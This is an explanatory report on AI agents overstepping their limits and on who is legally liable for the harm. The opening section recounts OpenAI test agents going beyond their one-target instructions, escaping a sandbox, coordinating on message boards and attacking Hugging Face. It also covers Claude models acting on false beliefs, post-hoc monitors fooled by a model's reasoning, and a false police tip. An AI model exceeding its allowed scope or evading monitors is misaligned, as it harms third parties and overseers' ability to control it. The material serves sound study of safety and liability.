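OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents designing and carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people seem ready to accept what it implies. (The author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) In contrast, people directed the criminal and espionage campaigns that Anthropic had documented earlier.

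Other accounts put more weight on how the tests were set up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Claude incidents as ones in which the environment accidentally gave the model false information and the model believed it. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In both companies' tests, the agents had been told to break into something and the usual safeguards were not running. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions its customers get.

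In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI's first statement did advertise the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But later reports, in August, said staff had seen the message board in June and let the test continue, which is bad publicity for OpenAI. Hugging Face had also detected the break-in independently.

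The badly built tests explain how the agents got the opportunity to overstep, but not why they took it. OpenAI's instructions limited its agents to one weakness in one program, and many of them wrote that they were going beyond this. The defence that the agents were following instructions is stronger for Claude, whose instructions set no limits on where to look. Among Claude models, it is weaker for Mythos 5 than for its successors, since Mythos 5 did far more harm when Anthropic put them in the same simulation. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given it internet access for that test, so a mistaken belief that it was offline cannot have been the cause.

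"Outlier" also understates how often this happened. OpenAI's agents created message boards in May and again in July, and reached the internet by several different routes. The hundredfold reduction doesn't settle the matter either, because if it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and it took only one to start the main message board.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that companies can lose track of what their agents are doing for weeks while the agents cause real damage, but weak evidence about a more extreme loss of control, in which AI systems resist people who try to stop them. The agents showed little sign of trying to deceive humans, and when Hugging Face revoked their access, some waited for it to return. Nobody has established how they would have responded to an attempted shutdown, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether they would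 have done worse under other circumstances.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its parameters. It removed the package service from its sandboxes and added more layers of isolation, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to give a model access to the internet. It also paused a stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

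OpenAI changed its monitoring most. It already had software that read its coding agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it had already improved those monitors using knowledge of the incident, so they may do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

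When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a run afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Another new monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models until testers agreed to new rules. Testers must check that the sandbox is sealed, watch runs as they happen and state which systems are off limits. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told that it has no internet access may conclude that anything it reaches is fake. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests and has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

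Testers must now also confirm that each task can be solved. That would remove much of the pressure that led to the Hugging Face attack, but a test of what the newest models can do will always need some tasks that nobody has solved yet. Outside tests, people often give agents impossible jobs without knowing it. OpenAI has therefore started to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping. By that standard, an agent does well if it reports that the supplies cost $230 and waits for an answer, although it would fail a test that counted only completed orders.

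## Who answers in law for what an agent does

Better training and monitoring may make agents overstep less often, but when an agent does damage, someone still has to bear the loss. Courts often decide who is to blame by asking what a person knew or intended. Most serious crimes and some civil wrongs, including fraud, require a guilty state of mind, such as intending the harm or consciously ignoring a known risk. An agent can cause the same harm even when its principal, its maker and everyone else involved expected a harmless result. The law does not treat the agent as having a guilty mind of its own, so the victim may have no one to hold responsible under these rules.

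Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) argues that the law should judge AI by objective standards of conduct and hold the people behind it responsible when it falls short. Much of civil law already works this way, through four sets of rules that a single accident can illustrate.

### A price list and a crashed server

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to compare prices for 40 items by Friday. One small parts dealer limits how many pages each visitor can open on its website per hour. To finish on time, the agent splits the job among 200 sub-agents, each of which stays under the limit. Together they crash the dealer's server and corrupt its order records, costing the dealer $40,000 in repairs and lost sales.

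The dealer has four possible defendants:

- the user, meaning the manager and also her employer, which normally answers for what its staff do at work
- the deployer, which built the shopping agent around someone else's model and sells it
- the model developer
- the tool provider, whose browser tool can cap the number of simultaneous sessions but comes with the cap switched off.

A criminal case would probably fail against all of them. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes damage to a computer only if someone intended either the damage or the unauthorised access, and the manager just wanted a price list. A civil claim is the dealer's more realistic option.

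### Agency law

Under the common law of agency, a principal has to honour contracts that the agent was authorised to make. The principal also has to honour an unauthorised contract if the principal's own conduct led the other side to think the agent was authorised to make it. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

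These rules apply to people, though they seem to suit AI agents too. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. That is a problem for the dealer, because an employer's liability for a careless employee depends on the employee's own wrong. If software cannot be careless in law, there is no wrong for anyone else to answer for. A court willing to extend the rule to software would also have to decide whether the agent was working for the manager or the deployer. The manager gave the agent its task, but the deployer controls how it works, and customers usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's mistakes.

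Treating software as an instrument works better for contracts. In State Farm v. Bockhorst, a 1972 American case, an insurer had to honour a policy that its computer had renewed, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an article by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Claude, running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. By the same reasoning, the owner of such a machine could not get the console back just by blaming the software, though a customer who knew the offer was a mistake would be in a weaker position.

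The best-known ruling on automated advice is the Canadian case that gave Sookman's article its title. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a death in the family, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

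The case is famous but has limited legal weight, because it was decided by a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case did not establish what reasonable care would have required. Sookman later added that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI, citing the Canadian Bar Association's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Two law professors at the University of Ottawa had expected the outcome, because they think a principal should answer for its agent's misbehavior. The decision is still a useful warning to companies that hope to avoid liability by treating their software as a separate party.

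### Negligence

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a plaintiff in a California negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts also consider whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the breach. It is usually enough that a careful company would have expected an agent to overload a website in some way, even if nobody foresaw the 200 sub-agents in particular.

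American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one shopping job in 100,000 causes a crash like the dealer's. For the manager, the expected loss from her one job is 40 cents, so it would make little sense for her to spend even five minutes checking the agent's plan. The deployer runs two million jobs a year and can expect 20 crashes costing $800,000. If a cap on simultaneous sessions would cost it $50,000 a year and prevent nearly all of them, leaving it out is negligent.

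The model developer is harder to sue because it never saw the task or the scaffold. Its legal position would be weaker if its own tests had shown that the model tends to work around limits and it had not told deployers. Public incidents such as the Hugging Face attack also make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not imagine an agent damaging a stranger's computers.

The dealer may still lose on other grounds. Many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the dealer would want to show that its corrupted records count as damaged property. It would also need the trajectory to prove which decision caused the crash, and the deployer may have the only copy.

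Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section was added by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

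AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A deployer could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have predicted what the agent did. Judges will have to distinguish these two arguments, which can sound much alike.

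### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the victim cannot point to a careless employee. The deployer's agent might be defective because its design lacks a cap or because its warnings are inadequate. In the United States, courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design claims against the makers of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead, treating the app as a product. Many states also require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was practical, which raises many of the same questions as reasonable care.

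The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI systems. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The maker of the finished product is liable for a defect, and so is the maker of a defective component, which could be the model or the browser tool. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the court can presume either one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

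The dealer would get none of this help, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It also does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes. A neighbour could claim if the agent had destroyed her private archive of family photographs. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

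A second European proposal would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused harm from AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so businesses like the dealer must rely on each country's ordinary rules.

### Strict liability

For a few activities, the law makes people pay for harm however careful they were. The standard example is demolition with explosives. American courts mainly ask whether the activity stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care and whether it is uncommon, and a task like comparing toner prices meets neither test.

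The argument is stronger for a developer that tests a powerful hacking agent with its safeguards off. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), the English courts held a mill owner liable when water escaped from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. An agent that escapes from a sandbox is a little like that water. Later English decisions have narrowed the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, so the comparison may not persuade a judge.

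The table shows how the dealer's claims might fare under ordinary American rules.

| Defendant | The dealer's best argument | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| User | She set a tight deadline and used the agent for her employer's business | She had no reason to expect a crash |
| Deployer | It could have capped the sessions cheaply, and its product was unsafe without a cap | Nobody could have foreseen this behaviour |
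| Model developer | It knew that the model works around limits and gave no warning | It controlled neither the errand nor the scaffold |
| Tool provider | It shipped the tool with the cap switched off | The deployer could have switched it on |

The deployer is the most natural defendant, because it chose the tools and could have prevented the crash for many users at once. If the court finds several defendants at fault, it can divide the damages among them.

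### Whose visit to Amazon?

Website owners have tried to use hacking law against the companies that make agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out and complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

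The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges reasoned that the hacking law applies to persons and that the assistant is a tool, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

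The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers negligence and product liability. Their reasoning also depends on how Comet works. A court could reach a different result for agents that run a browser on the deployer's own servers, because those servers contact the website directly.

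Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused to change its ruling on September 10. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted.

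Contract law puts the customer at more risk than she may realise. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service, and it was the customer who accepted those terms. If the parts dealer's terms ban automated visits and the manager has an account there, the dealer could sue her employer for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. It could also close her account, which costs less than a lawsuit.

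### Should developers pay?

Supporters of developer liability point out that a developer can correct a fault in every agent built on its model, while a user can watch only her own. The developer also knows most about how the model behaves. A stranger such as the dealer never agreed to the risk or had a chance to negotiate. If developers do not pay for such harm, a company that skips safety tests has lower costs than one that runs them.

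Opponents of developer liability reply that a model has many uses, and that its developer cannot foresee every task or inspect all the software others build around it. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot withdraw a faulty version. Fear of lawsuits might keep useful models off the market, especially those from small companies. It could also make developers more secretive, because plaintiffs' lawyers would treat published reports of agents overstepping as admissions of fault. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models.

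Liability also deters poorly when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify on prevention. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. To set those extra damages, courts would have to estimate how close a case came to disaster, which is very hard.

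The case for holding a developer liable is strongest when it controls everything, as it does in its own tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." The objection that a developer does not know the task or scaffold does not apply there, because OpenAI chose the task, built the sandbox and switched off the classifiers.

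### The EU AI Act

Lawsuits come after the damage, so governments also regulate companies beforehand. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest such law. Most of its duties for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk, largely by intended use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the shopping agent but would apply to an agent sold for sorting job applications, though a general assistant can do both tasks.

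In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits products with fixed limits and stable risks, made and used by people with clearly separate roles. Agents gain new tools after release and choose their own steps. Responsibility is also spread over many companies, and each knows only part of what matters. In the dealer's case, the developer might know that the model works around obstacles and the deployer that sub-agents can run in parallel, while only the manager knew about the Friday deadline. The Act measures performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, which are poor predictors of whether an agent will finish a long errand acceptably.

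Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and requires much more against misuse than the Act itself does. These rules would apply to many models used in agents, even when the agent is not high-risk.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Nobody planned the Hugging Face attack as a real-world test, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers tests in a sandbox that leaks. The code of practice is clearer, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks during development too.

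### State safety laws and internal testing

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

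These laws make parts of the companies' voluntary promises legally binding. California's requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. The exemption might not cover ExploitGym, which tests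 hacking rather than deception, but a company could still argue that fooling a test's scorer does not raise the risk of catastrophe.

Smaller incidents fall well below these thresholds. The dealer's crash would not count, nor would the false tip that a Claude model submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026 (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). So regulators will learn little from these reports about how often agents overstep in everyday use.

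Congress may also override the states. A draft bill from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp in CQ-Roll Call. One of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, has also introduced a U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, which would create federal oversight of the most advanced AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more drastic bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office presented it as a response to increasingly advanced models and agents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems, cut off individual users and report certain incidents within 15 days. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a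 year from them.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The incidents that count include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring and loss of control. But they count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail). The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power. The draft is dated July 13, three days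 before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its writers probably did not have that case in mind.

A government lawyer could try to argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of its environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a benchmark run fits that phrase well. The bill also covers technology that a company makes available to others, so an unreleased research model might fall outside the bill anyway.

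Outside tests, the bill may cover too much. Its definition of losing control sets no minimum level of harm, and one of its examples is a system that alters safety restrictions without permission. On a literal reading, a company might have to report every coding agent that switches off a check on a customer's computer. Congress could fix both problems by adding a minimum level of harm and by limiting the exclusion for tests to those whose effects stay inside the test. Removing the exclusion altogether would make companies report misbehavior that experiments were designed to provoke.

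The government can already shut down a model indirectly. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

### Guidance for companies that use agents

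In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people accountable, build in technical controls and help users meet their own responsibilities. An organisation remains responsible for what its agents do. To follow the framework in the dealer's case, the manager's employer would have had to decide beforehand which websites the agent could visit and who would watch it.

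In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agent security and identity. A common way for agents to identify themselves could settle part of Amazon's complaint and would let the dealer count 200 sub-agents as one visitor.

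Voluntary standards can matter in court, because a judge or jury may look at what the industry normally does when deciding what reasonable care required. If capping simultaneous sessions became standard practice, the deployer would struggle to explain why it had not capped them.

### Legal personhood for AI

Some scholars would let victims sue the agent itself. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, and a claimant can sue a company without finding out which employee made the mistake. An AI with its own legal identity could likewise hold money or insurance and pay for the damage it causes. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never adopted it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) makes a different argument, that advanced AI systems with goals of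 their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and make contracts.

Making an agent a legal person could also shield the people who profit from it. If the shopping agent had $10,000 of its own and nobody else were liable, the dealer would lose $30,000 of its $40,000. Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot shows how a company might use such a rule. Kolt's objections to punishing software also apply, since an agent does not fear a fine and its maker can start another copy. Courts would then have to decide whether the defendant was the model, the product or one of the 201 instances that worked on the price list.

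Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Salib and Goldstein's proposal concerns future systems that may have lasting goals. Today's incidents are poor evidence for it because the agents involved were mostly trying too hard to finish their tasks. Governments can solve the dealer's practical problem without giving the agent rights by requiring every deployer to register its agents and insure them for a minimum amount, as car owners must in many countries. The dealer could then find out whom to claim from and be reasonably sure of getting paid.
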